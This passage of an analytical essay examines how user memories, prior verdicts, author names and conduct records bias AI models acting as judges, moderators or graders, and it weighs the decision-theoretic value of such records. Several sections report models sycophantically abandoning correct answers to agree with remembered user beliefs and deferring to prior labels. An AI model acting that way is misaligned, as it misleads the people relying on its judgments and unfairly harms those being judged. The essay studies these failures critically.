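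When the researchers removed the memories and asked five models the same questions, the average failure rate was about 30%. When they replaced the memories with another imaginary user's in a sample of 50 cases, failure rates fell from between 59% and 100% to between 6% and 42%. The stored beliefs therefore caused most of the failures on these questions, though such questions may be rare. Gemini 3 Pro used helpful memories well, failing to make full use of them in only 4% of cases, but it still failed every sycophancy case at least once.

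### Warmer answers, unchanged blame

The best contrary evidence comes from Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They separate how a model treats someone from what it concludes. Treatment covers sympathy and tentative phrasing, which an assistant could reasonably adapt to the person. Conclusions cover whether the model accepts the user's account of the problem, blames the user or gives up its own position, and a judge's verdict belongs in this category.

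GPT-4o wrote 500 short character sketches from randomly drawn attributes such as age, job and personality traits. Nine models answered questions with and without a sketch, and another model compared each pair of answers. If the sketch made no difference, that model should rate the answer given with the sketch higher on any given quality about half the time.

For 250 Reddit quarrels in which the forum had blamed the poster, the personalized answer was more sympathetic in 63.8% of pairs and more hedged in 68.3%. It assigned more responsibility to the user in 50.3%, and no model differed significantly from 50%. For 250 requests for personal advice, the personalized answers were again warmer and more hedged, but they were more accepting of the user's framing in only 26.8% of pairs. Personalization made the models more likely to challenge how the user saw the problem.

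The result was the opposite in debates, where a model first argued a position and the user then agreed or disagreed with it. The reply written with a sketch was more open to the user's opinion than the one written without it in 70.4% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl then ran ten-round debates with a single model, Qwen3 235B. The model abandoned its position significantly more often when rebuttals drew on the opponent's supposed personal experience, but not when it was given only a sketch.

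The proposed explanation for the difference uses a distinction that the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard made in 1955. People conform to others partly because others may know something (informational influence) and partly because they want to be accepted (normative influence). An adviser who learns that a client is anxious and impulsive can use those details to diagnose the client's problem, and so to challenge the client. In a debate between equals, the same details draw attention to the relationship and make it harder to disagree. A model that has learned from human writing might reproduce both patterns.

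This is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of the model's role, because the advice questions and the debates also differed in subject, format and scoring. A cleaner test would keep the question fixed and tell the model to answer it as an adviser, a friend or a judge.

The finding about blame seems to contradict Jain and colleagues, who used quarrels from the same forum. But Kelley and Riedl gave their models random sketches with no instruction about how to use them, while Jain and colleagues used profiles from real histories and told their models to personalize. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found almost no effect from a profile that didn't fit the user, and a random sketch isn't matched to any user. A profile may change a verdict only when it bears on the claim or when the prompt tells the model to use it. None of the three teams varied the fit and the instruction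 separately, so this is a guess.

The 50.3% is an average, like the totals in a swap test, so shifts for and against the user could cancel out. Kelley and Riedl's result is good evidence against a general lean towards the user, but it doesn't show that each verdict would have been the same without the sketch.

### How a stored opinion reaches the answer

The best-supported mechanism is that memory software keeps what the user believed but loses what was wrong with it. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated users who defended a mistaken view to an assistant, then asked a model a question on the same subject. In the moral part of the test, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong action. With the whole conversation in its prompt, GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer for the user's preferred one in 5.7% of cases. With notes from Mem0, a commercial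 memory service, it did so in 41.2%. With two other services, the rates were 34.3% and 18.1%. The rate changed far less on questions about science and medicine, reaching 3.5% with Mem0, perhaps because the model had firmer knowledge to weigh against the notes.

Mem0 writes its notes mostly from the user's side of a conversation, so the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the mistaken view (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). It dropped to 6.9% if the user had conceded the mistake. When Bensal and colleagues replaced the notes with a similarly compressed summary of both sides, the rate fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. This is strong evidence that omitting the assistant's objections caused much of the problem, though the users and their errors were synthetic.

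Mem0's record of a user's correct view also moved GPT-5.2 to the right answer about 87% of the time in moral cases it had first answered wrongly. The model was deferring to whatever the notes contained. A party might rehearse its case in something like the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator and hear several good objections. If a memory of that session reaches the model that drafts the award, and the notes record the party's theory but omit the objections, the opponent would be worse off than if the model had read the full transcript.

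A model may also give too much weight to what it remembers. *OP-Bench* (2026), by Hu, Long and colleagues, tests for excessive personalization. It includes 100 questions that present moral or social dilemmas and invite the model to take the user's side. Scores run from 0 for complete deference to 100 for complete resistance. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.4 without memory and between 43.4 and 51.0 with four different memory systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 87.8 to between 56.2 and 67.0. Hu and colleagues also examined attention, the internal weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its prompt. After adjusting for length, they found that the models they examined gave remembered text more than twice as much attention as they gave the question. This is consistent with models overweighting memory but doesn't prove it, because attention is only a rough guide to what caused an answer.

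Better retrieval wouldn't solve the problem. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, traced the errors of a small model, Qwen3-8B, under several memory systems. With three of these systems, 61% to 62% of the errors occurred even though the system had retrieved the relevant memory. In one task, the model had to follow evidence that conflicted with something the user had said earlier. One system supplied both the evidence and the conflicting memory every time, but Qwen3-8B was right in only 26% of cases. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right in 83% with the same system, so the outcome depends heavily on which model uses the memory.

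The deference may come from training. Developers commonly train models on human ratings, and one explanation for sycophancy is that raters reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement in three collections of ratings, often in cases where agreement was warranted. They found more support for a second explanation, that sycophancy can arise when an AI judge scores the model against a written standard during training. One standard, meant to reward "social harmony", required the judge to favour responses that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers trained a small Llama model on 20 such values and on their opposites. Training on the values produced inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% for the opposites. The gap is modest, and the researchers had picked values they expected to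 show it. However, a company building an AI mediator might choose a value like social harmony.

### From an assistant to a judge

These experiments mix two processes that can occur separately in an adjudicating system. A model may tend toward answers that please the person it is talking to, or it may treat whatever its memory contains as evidence. The first process applies only to users, such as a patient typing symptoms into a triage chatbot or a party putting its case to an AI mediator. Someone whose post is reported is usually not a user, nor is a student whose essay is being marked.

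A model can treat memory as evidence whenever the memory is in its prompt, so it should also do this when it judges a dispute and serves neither party. The memory could also count against the person remembered. The studies above all measured whether models became too agreeable, but none measured whether a discreditable history made them too harsh, which is the greater worry in moderation. The effect might also reach other people. Pulipaka and colleagues identified a pattern in which a model applies the user's traits to somebody else in a similar situation, and models failed in 45.1% of the cases built to test it. In a dispute, a model making this error would judge one party by what it remembers about the other.

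Kelley and Riedl's result on blame is the closest of these findings to adjudication, because the model had to assign fault. But it was given only the user's account, and anyone deciding a dispute should hear both sides. Giving a model both accounts doesn't remove the bias, since Christian and Mazor found that swapping "my side" and "their side" shifted verdicts even without memory. An institution could therefore delete every profile and still favour whichever party its prompt presents as the user.

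The debates are relevant to appeals, where people contest a decision that went against them. Qwen3 235B gave way more often to opponents who argued from personal experience. This can be reasonable, because a judge has to be open to persuasion and a personal account can contain relevant facts. It would be a fault if the same facts persuaded the model less without the personal story.

Newer models look less susceptible in some of these tests. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change in Jain and colleagues' quarrels, and Claude 4.6 Opus hardly moved on SycoDrift. But GPT-5.2, which did best on PersistBench, switched from right answers to wrong ones in 41.2% of moral cases when given Mem0's notes. A model that does well with one kind of memory may do badly with another, so an institution would have to test its own combination of model and memory software. It would also have to repeat the test after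 each upgrade, since even the newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already have successors.

None of these studies gave a model a memory of one party and then asked it to decide between two. A simple experiment would give the model the same dispute between A and B with a memory of A, of B or of neither, and vary whether A, B or a neutral clerk asks for the verdict. If the model favors whoever is asking, the memory should matter mainly when the remembered party asks, but if it treats memory as evidence, the verdict should shift even when the clerk asks.

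## Do names and earlier verdicts change a model's judgment?

Even a system with no user to flatter may prejudge the author of a reported post if its prompt includes the author's name or an earlier reviewer's decision. People have a similar bias called *anchoring*, in which an earlier number or verdict influences a later judgment that should be independent of it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel in front of people, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the UN. Those who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%.

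### An earlier score in the prompt

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether language models anchor when they mark texts. They prepared 20 texts of decent quality, including summaries, stories, code reviews and factual answers. Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions that shouldn't have affected the score, since the text stayed the same. In the plain condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the marking criteria. In the revision condition, it also said that the text was a revision. In the anchored condition, it added an attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers had drawn at random from 0 to just under 4. The prior score was always a fail, to imitate a workflow in which only rejected texts are reviewed again.

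The models returned 185,271 valid ratings, and seven of the eight scored the texts lower in the anchored condition than in the plain one. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.706 and its pass rate by 22.29 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.411 and its pass rate by 14.40 points. Two Llama models' scores hardly changed. Scores for code reviews fell by only 0.047 on average, while scores for the other three kinds of text fell by about 0.3. Scores for factual answers fell at least as much as scores for stories, so the effect isn't confined to matters of taste. The attempt number may have caused part of the drop, since it appeared only alongside the prior score.

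The researchers then used 441 real messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had sorted the messages into three classes, and an older classifier had got 222 of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 reviewed those 222 messages, it corrected 21.62% without seeing the classifier's label and 11.26% when it saw the label. Showing the label therefore reduced corrections by 48%.

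The classifier had judged the other 219 messages correctly, and for these the researchers put a wrong label in the prompt. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of them correctly without any label. With the wrong label, it switched to that label on 17 of the 167, or 10.18%. A few of those might have changed on an ordinary rerun, but accuracy across all 219 also fell from 76.26% to 68.49%, a larger drop than chance would easily explain.

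Appeals are similar. A user whose post was removed wants a second opinion, but one from a model that has read the first verdict is not fully independent. The platform may not notice, because a high rate of upheld decisions looks like evidence that the original decisions were good. Withholding the first verdict loses little information, since the second reviewer still has the whole case file.

### Whether the model can disregard it

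Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried instructing the model to disregard prior scores and revision history. This worked fairly well on the messages with wrong labels. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 74.43% with or without the label, and it switched to the wrong label in only 4.29% of the cases it had otherwise judged correctly. But the instruction failed when GPT-4.1 scored a summary. The anchored condition lowered the score by 0.457 with the instruction and 0.429 without it. Asking the model to analyse the summary step by step increased the drop to 0.633. The scoring test used a single summary, so it shows that success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another, but not how often such instructions fail.

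To find the mechanism, the researchers examined the probabilities that GPT-4.1 assigned to each possible digit before it wrote a score. For one piece of creative writing, the probability of a score starting with 5 was 0.926 in the plain condition. In the anchored condition it fell to almost zero, and nearly all of the probability moved to 4. A prior score of 1.0 had practically the same effect as one of 3.9. Ordinary anchoring should produce a bigger drop for the lower number, so GPT-4.1 seems to have responded to the existence of an earlier failure rather than to its severity.

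This can't be the whole explanation, because on the summary GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each point of the prior score. The warning removed that relationship but not the overall drop. A small Llama model partly reproduced the pattern from the creative writing, and two larger ones did not. Still, if the existence of an earlier failure is sometimes enough to lower a score, recording a violation as "minor" may do little to protect its author.

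### Names, origins and prestige

Naming an author can also bias a model's judgment. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on contested topics, and varied only the stated author. When no source was named, average agreement was above 90%. Agreement fell when the stated author was "a person from China". The drop was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6.18% overall and 24.43% on international relations.

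DeepSeek scored a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 similarly cut its score for a statement praising universal public healthcare from 95% to 0% when the statement was attributed to an American. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models were judging whether a view fitted its supposed author, rather than showing hostility towards a nationality. This kind of judgment could still harm a dissident if a model misread their post as insincere.

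These models are now old, and newer ones show smaller average effects. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) submitted four of his own texts to Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon under six filenames, such as "Document_from_Chen" and "Document_from_Claude". He collected 10,944 marks for writing quality on a scale from 0 to 10. The average effect of a filename was usually 0.1 to 0.2 points, and no model consistently favoured its own family.

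Marks for individual texts shifted much more than the averages did. Changing the filename moved Sonnet's average mark for one text by as much as 0.85, which is 44% of the gap between its best and worst texts. Gemini gave "Chen" 0.05 less than "Sergey" overall, but it gave "Chen" 0.24 more on one text and 0.35 less on another. Opposite shifts like these largely cancelled out in the average, as they can in a swap test. Popov found similar shifts in a second study with 90 texts written by models.

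The effect of a filename also depends on how the model receives it. Popov had to put the filename in the prompt, where a Claude label raised Sonnet's mark for one text from 3.56 to 4.25. When he uploaded the same text as a file, the label lowered the mark from 4.77 to 4.49.

Some tests find no effect of identity. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open-weight models review 165 conference papers with the authors hidden, listed at prestigious universities or listed at obscure ones. Qwen2.5-VL's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 respectively. But the models also barely distinguished good papers from bad ones, which left little room for bias in their scores. With authors hidden and figures removed, every group of papers, from clear rejects to clear accepts, averaged between 7.0 and 7.2, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8.

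Some evidence suggests that status influences models less than it influences people in legal settings. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested the *halo effect*, in which one trait, such as prestige, influences unrelated judgments. Five models decided the same discrimination case against an ordinary company and a prestigious one, and awarded about 1.6 to 3.0 times as much against the prestigious one, compared with about 3 times in people. When an expert witness came from Ohio State instead of Yale, the models rated a death sentence 0.1 to 0.6 points out of 10 more likely, compared with 1.5 points in people. The exception was DeepSeek V3.1, which sentenced a doctor to about a year more than a receptionist for the same embezzlement, while people add about eight months.

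Liu ran each version only ten times per model and took the human figures from other studies, so the comparison is rough. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a much larger test, is less encouraging. It used 1,100 Chinese judicial documents and changed one legally irrelevant detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or the level of the court. With randomness at its minimum, 14 of 15 models showed systematic bias in their sentences. Where the bias was significant, it tended to resemble that of human judges, with lighter sentences for women and heavier ones for people registered as rural residents. More accurate models were also more biased, perhaps because a model that learns to predict judges' decisions also learns their prejudices. Most of the models were small or mid-sized, so the largest current ones may behave differently.

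### When hiding the name changes little

Hiding names doesn't always stop models from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. To separate favouritism from quality, they compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. With names hidden, the models ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other models did. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own nearly three places higher.

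The researchers ran the ranking on a subset of 200 questions with names hidden and with names shown. Showing the names reduced self-preference slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Self-preference probably persists when names are hidden because a model favors style and reasoning like its own, and these remain in the text.

Text can also reveal its human author. According to *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), language models given a few candidate authors can pick up signs of authorship in short scientific texts that human reviewers can't reliably detect. A model may therefore be better than a teacher at identifying who wrote an unnamed essay. However, style can reveal an author's record, such as earlier violations on a platform, only to a model that has the record or knows the person from its training.

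When several models decide together, hiding their names may even increase their influence on one another. Dietrich's *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) studied a system in which three models score political statements from −2 to +2 on each of three qualities. If they disagree, each sees the others' scores and reasons and may revise its own. Dietrich measured how far the models' scores moved towards one another with names shown and with names hidden throughout. Hiding the names reduced this movement by 0.030 when all three models were Claude, 0.037 when all were Gemini and 0.087 when all were GPT, but increased it by 0.031 when the three came from different companies. Hiding the names in only one of the two places where they appeared had almost no effect.

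None of these differences was statistically significant, so they are weak evidence that anonymity does harm. The other models' earlier scores and arguments had far more influence than their names. Even with every name hidden, the models' scores moved towards one another by 0.21 to 0.57 points on average. This movement isn't necessarily a fault, because a good argument can justify changing a score.

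### From random scores to real records

The anchoring experiments don't apply directly to conduct records, because their prior scores were random and a real record is informative. Someone who has posted spam nine times is more likely than a stranger to be posting spam now, though that doesn't establish how much accuracy the record adds. The models' input also didn't reveal that the scores were random. A careful human marker who learned that a colleague had failed an essay might reasonably look at it more harshly. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore showed that the models' judgments weren't independent, but not that they were unreasonable.

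Still, there are signs that models don't weigh earlier verdicts sensibly. If GPT-4.1 had treated the prior creative writing score as evidence, a 1.0 should have counted for more than a 3.9. In the industry test, the old classifier was wrong about half the time, but nothing in the prompt indicated this. Conduct records have the same gap when they list violations but not how often such findings are wrong.

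The experiment closest to a test of conduct records used past decisions about other requests. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models decide refunds and claims under written policies, with three similar past cases in the prompt. They chose requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. In one, a customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed its advertised co-op mode. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six tries when the past cases were marked "deny", and in all six when the same cases were marked "approve". Across 65 requests under nine policies, switching the past decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points.

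The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the decisions removed, DeepSeek approved new requests 26.2 points less often when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial, possibly because the new request looked weaker beside deserving ones. The effect was about as strong on requests that human annotators would have approved as on those they would have denied, so it wasn't simply correcting errors. A record that lists only verdicts could therefore affect a new decision quite differently from one that also includes the old posts.

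In a separate run, switching the decisions in the past cases moved approval by 43 points when those cases were near-copies of the request, but by only 9 when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. If conduct records work the same way, an old sanction for harassment should have little effect on a decision about copyright, but an old sanction for an ambiguous joke could decide a later case about another ambiguous joke. Yao and colleagues presented the past cases as similar ones from a database, though, rather than as the customer's own history, which a model might weigh more heavily.

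If earlier verdicts influenced new ones, the record would also become less informative over time. Suppose two authors post equally harmless jokes, and a system wrongly removes 10% of such jokes from authors with clean records and 20% from authors with one violation. If only one of the two has a joke removed early on, the system will then remove that author's jokes at twice the rate of the other's. After a year that author will look like a repeat offender, and each new removal will seem to confirm the earlier ones, even though both authors behaved the same way.

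Letting people respond to their record may not undo its effect on a model's judgment. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. The statement left between 68% and 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model, and in 15 of the 20 models it made the average verdict slightly harsher. Those statements were mostly emotional appeals, and a factual correction to a record might work better. An institution that relies on a right of reply should test this by giving its model a false entry and a sound rebuttal, then checking whether the verdict matches the one the model gives without either.

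## How much accuracy does information about the person add?

An earlier verdict can contain real information even if a model misuses it, so a platform that hides the conduct record from its moderation system loses information that could make decisions more accurate. An exact result in decision theory seems at first to favour giving every adjudicating system everything the institution knows.

### Free information and the ideal judge

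In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the answer that the statistician I. J. Good gave in 1967. Good imagined someone who holds definite probabilities, revises them correctly when evidence arrives, and always takes the action with the best expected result. Such a person never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before acting.

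The proof is short. Suppose a judge must choose an action a, such as removing a post or leaving it up, and will suffer a loss L(a) that depends on whether the post really breaks the rule. The author's record could turn out to be any of e₁, …, eₙ. Then

Σₖ P(eₖ) · minₐ E[L(a) | eₖ] ≤ minₐ Σₖ P(eₖ) · E[L(a) | eₖ].

The left side is the expected loss of a judge who reads the record and picks the best action for it, and the right side is the expected loss of a judge who picks one action without reading it. A judge who reads the record can still take the action they would have taken without it, so reading can't raise the expected loss. It lowers the expected loss only if some possible record would change the judge's choice.

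Frank Ramsey had proved much the same thing in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved a more general theorem about when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. The theorem applies here because anyone who has both the case file and the record can delete the record and be left with the case file. An ideal judge with both will therefore do at least as well as one with only the case file, whatever the losses are.

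Good held that his argument for gathering new evidence also covers using evidence already in hand, though critics could say it does not. He reasoned that existing evidence is like a record, and that consulting a record is itself an observation. A platform that already stores an author's history has such a record to consult.

### The same post from two authors

Suppose a post is ambiguous, and posts that look like it are four times as common among violations as among permitted posts. Before reading it, the system believes that an account with no strikes breaks the rule in 5% of its posts, and an account with several strikes in 40%. Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability, multiplies the odds of a violation by four in both cases:

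- clean account: odds of 1 to 19 become 4 to 19, a probability of 4/23, or about 17%
- account with strikes: odds of 2 to 3 become 8 to 3, a probability of 8/11, or about 73%

If the system removes any post that is more likely than not to break the rule, it will remove one author's post and leave up an identical post by the other.

Using the records improves accuracy. Of 200 such posts, 100 from accounts without strikes and 100 from accounts with them, about 17 of the first group and 73 of the second break the rule. Without the records, a system can only give each post the overall 45% chance of breaking the rule, so it leaves all 200 up and makes 90 mistakes. With the records, it removes only the posts from accounts with strikes and makes 44 mistakes.

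But the mistakes now fall on different people. Of the 44, 17 are violations that stay up, all from clean accounts, and 27 are permitted posts that come down, all from accounts with strikes. Account history alone decides whether an ambiguous post stays up, so an author with strikes who now follows the rule will still lose every ambiguous post.

The author's record affects the decision only when the content of the post leaves some doubt. With starting figures of 40% for an account with strikes and 5% for a clean account, a post from the account with strikes comes down if its content is more than 1.5 times as likely in a violation as in a permitted post. For the clean account, the content must be more than 19 times as likely. An explicit threat that is 100 times as likely in a violation comes down whoever posted it, and an ordinary holiday photo stays up. The starting figures are invented, and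 only tests on real posts can measure what an author's history adds in practice.

### Where a real model departs from the ideal

Good's judge weighs the record correctly, but a model may not. Suppose authors with strikes break the rule in 15% of their posts, and the model behaves as if the figure were 40%. An ambiguous post from one of them then has a 41% chance of being a violation and should stay up, but the model estimates 73% and removes it. On the same 200 posts, a system without the records would leave everything up and make about 59 mistakes. The system with the records would make about 76, even though the strikes are genuine and do predict violations.

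Language models are likely to make this kind of error, given that the size of an earlier mark had little effect on GPT-4.1's scores for creative writing in a study by Kapetanovic and colleagues.

A criminal record can also change the verdict without changing anyone's estimate of the facts. *Prior Convictions at Criminal Trials* (2009) discusses data in which juries were more likely to convict defendants with a known record. Yet they rated the evidence in those cases as no stronger than in cases where juries didn't know of a record and acquitted. Perhaps the jurors worried less about convicting such a person by mistake. *Crime and Prejudice* (Schrag and Scotchmer, 1994) treats a jury's prejudice against habitual criminals as less concern about convicting them wrongly.

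In the example, this would move the 50% threshold. If c is the harm of a wrongful removal and d is the harm of leaving a violation up, the system should remove a post when the probability of a violation exceeds c/(c + d). The threshold is 50% if the harms are equal. If a wrongful removal is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%, and even the author with strikes keeps the post. If a moderator cares so little about silencing a known offender that it treats c as only a fifth of d, the threshold for that author falls to just under 17%, and the moderator removes the ambiguous post even if the strikes have no predictive value. An institution could check for this by having its system report a probability with each verdict, although the probability a model states may not be the one it uses to decide.

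Good's result also depends on L including everything that matters. If L only counts mistakes, it leaves out who suffers them and whether that person had a chance to answer the record. The information must also be free, but a person loses privacy when software compiles a profile from their private conversations. Finally, Good assumed that looking at the evidence doesn't change the events being judged. That assumption fails if authors change what they post once they know their record counts.

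*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem also does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who can say only that an author breaks the rule in between 10% and 50% of posts. Most moderators probably have imprecise beliefs of this kind, and perhaps most models do too.

### How a mistaken strike reproduces itself

If the strikes themselves were errors, the author breaks the rule in 5% of posts, like anyone with a clean account, but the system still starts from an estimate of 40%. If the author publishes five ambiguous posts, the system removes all five, although on average fewer than one of them breaks the rule. Anyone who then checks the system's accuracy against its own records will find five more recorded violations and conclude that 40% was, if anything, too low.

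The system errs by recording each removal as a certain violation. It estimated a 73% chance that the post was a violation, and most of that estimate came from the account's old strikes, so the new strike largely repeats evidence already on the record. A Bayesian who tracked the source of the evidence would not count it again. A cruder remedy is to add a strike only when the post would also have been removed from an account with no strikes.

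This also shows why Good's theorem is not very reassuring in practice. It applies to a single decision by a judge with sound beliefs about the record, but an institution makes thousands of decisions and partly creates the record it will later consult.

### Accuracy about the act and accuracy about the person

The 73% combines the factor of four, which comes from the post, with the 40%, which comes from other posts. Many people feel that a verdict should depend on the post itself, even when the other posts would make it more accurate.

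In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) use a lottery to try to explain a similar feeling. You hold a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and the draw has taken place, but you haven't heard the result. You don't know that you lost. If you had read the winning numbers in a newspaper, you would know, even if the possibility of a misprint left you with the same one-in-a-million chance of having won. Had your ticket won, the newspaper would probably have printed different numbers, and you would not have believed that you lost. Philosophers call a belief *sensitive* if the believer would most probably not have held it had it been false.

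A finding that depends on the conduct record fails this test, because the record would show the same strikes even if today's joke were innocent. Enoch and colleagues suggest that character evidence is a kind of statistical evidence about one person, which may explain why it seems not to be about the specific action. But they doubt that this is a reason to exclude it. They seem right to prefer that their children live under courts that convict fewer innocent people rather than courts whose beliefs are philosophically better.

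Still, to compare two systems for accuracy, we have to decide what they are supposed to be accurate about, which is either an act or a person, depending on the decision.

A moderator deciding whether a post breaks a rule is judging the post, but the decision to suspend an account depends partly on what its owner is likely to do next. An arbitrator has to establish whether a builder finished a particular roof as the contract required, and the builder's earlier late jobs are a poor substitute for evidence about that roof. A grader judges the answer on the page. A student's earlier marks may well help to estimate ability, and Kelley's equation, a formula from test theory, can combine an expectation based on those marks with the new score. However, moving the mark towards the student's usual result makes it a less accurate measure of this essay, and students who have just written their best work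 lose the most.

Triage needs the best estimate of how much danger the patient's present condition poses, and the medical record can improve that estimate. An old heart attack would be in the record even if today's chest pain were indigestion, so a belief that depends on it isn't sensitive either. But the nurse isn't judging an act or accusing the patient of anything.

### The material an AI judge needs

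A model judges a specific piece of work much more accurately when it can see what that work had to conform to. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, October 2026) measured this on answers that AI assistants had written from retrieved passages, with errors already marked by human annotators. One assistant had told a user that the passages didn't include the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge model that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it could also see the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

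The judge in the main tests was Gemini 2.5 Flash, run three times on each answer. Kumar and colleagues kept its instructions the same and changed only the material given with the answer. In one condition, they gave it passages of the same length from a different question.

| Material shown with the answer | Share of marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 12.4 |
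| Passages for another question | 0.761 | 20.9 |
| The answer's own passages | 0.923 | 7.5 |

The wrong passages seem to help the judge find errors mostly because it complained about more of the text, and some complaints happened to identify a real error. False complaints rose by 69%. The right passages increased the share of errors found and reduced false complaints.

The figures for errors found should be read with some caution, because a second model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. On a larger sample from the same collection, a stricter matching method removed the advantage of seeing the source. But a separate test on 1,100 claims needed no matching, since people had labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. Averaged across supported and unsupported claims, the accuracy of three judges was 57% to 59% without the source document and 78% to 80% with it, while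 guessing would give 50%. Paying 10 to 17 times as much for a stronger judge did not make up for the missing document.

The judge also needed little of the source. With only the three sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, though it made slightly more false complaints. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the right source lowered the share of errors it found by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

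Kumar and colleagues tested documents, not information about authors, so their results apply to user profiles only by analogy. The analogy suggests that an author's history may be most dangerous when it stands in for missing evidence. For example, a moderation system might see an author's past posts but not the conversation in which the new post appeared, so little of what it reads would help it decide the case. A direct test would compare judgments of the same posts when the system is given the conversation, the author's history, a stranger's history of equal length, or no added context.

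By their general standard, a judge has seen enough when it can tell apart cases that deserve different verdicts. A system therefore needs to know who wrote a reclaimed slur if the rule depends on the author's identity. If two people post the same joke and one has also posted spam, the spam doesn't itself justify different verdicts and can only change how likely it is that its author meant the joke in a forbidden way.

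### If the record decides, behaving well earns little

There is another reason to keep an accurate record out of a verdict. In 2001 the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico argued that trials exclude character evidence to preserve people's incentives to obey the law. When someone is deciding whether to commit a crime, their record already exists, and the prosecutor could use it whatever they decide. What deters them is the difference that their choice makes. Enoch and Fisher (2013), in *Statistical Evidence*, apply the argument to a bus company deciding how careful to be, and the same quantity matters there:

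P(punishment | breaks the rule) − P(punishment | obeys it).

A record that raises the second probability narrows the gap, even if it makes verdicts more accurate on average.

We can test this with the moderation example. Suppose 80% of violations and 20% of permitted posts look like the ambiguous one, and all other posts look milder. The system removes any post that is more than 50% likely to be a violation. The table adds an author with a very long record, whom the system expects to break the rule in 90% of posts.

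| Author | Removal if the post breaks the rule | Removal if it doesn't | Gain from obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean account (5%) | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Several strikes (40%) | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Very long record (90%) | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Anyone, if the system ignores records and removes every ambiguous post | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

Sanchirico's argument is right about the author with the very long record. The system estimates a 69% chance that even a mild post from that account is a violation, so it removes everything the author posts, and the author gains nothing by following the rules. The incentive also weakens for the owner of a clean account, who can post ambiguous violations without losing any, though a blatant one would still come down. But the author with several strikes has as much reason to obey as under a system that ignores records. The incentive problem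 therefore depends on how far the record dominates the decision, and a modest record may not cause it.

*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (2020) proves a general version of this result for groups with different crime rates. An adjudicator who wants to minimise crime, rather than mistakes, should require the same strength of evidence for everyone and ignore how often each group offends, because using the group's rate only distorts the incentive to obey the law.

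A conduct record differs from membership of a group because people partly make their own records. If courts use a record against repeat offenders, people have more reason not to acquire one. This is the main reply to Sanchirico, and Enoch and colleagues accept it. *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) models this effect over two periods. Someone tempted to offend in the first period knows that a conviction will bring punishment now and a heavier punishment for any second offence.

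However, their model makes the sanction, but not the verdict, depend on the record. A platform that followed the courts would likewise consult the record only when setting the sanction. A first strike would still have lasting consequences, and an author with a long record would still gain by obeying. If the record affects the verdict instead, the first strike may deter just as well, but the platform can no longer deter people who already have many strikes. It also punishes authors whose first strike was a mistake, which does not deter anyone.

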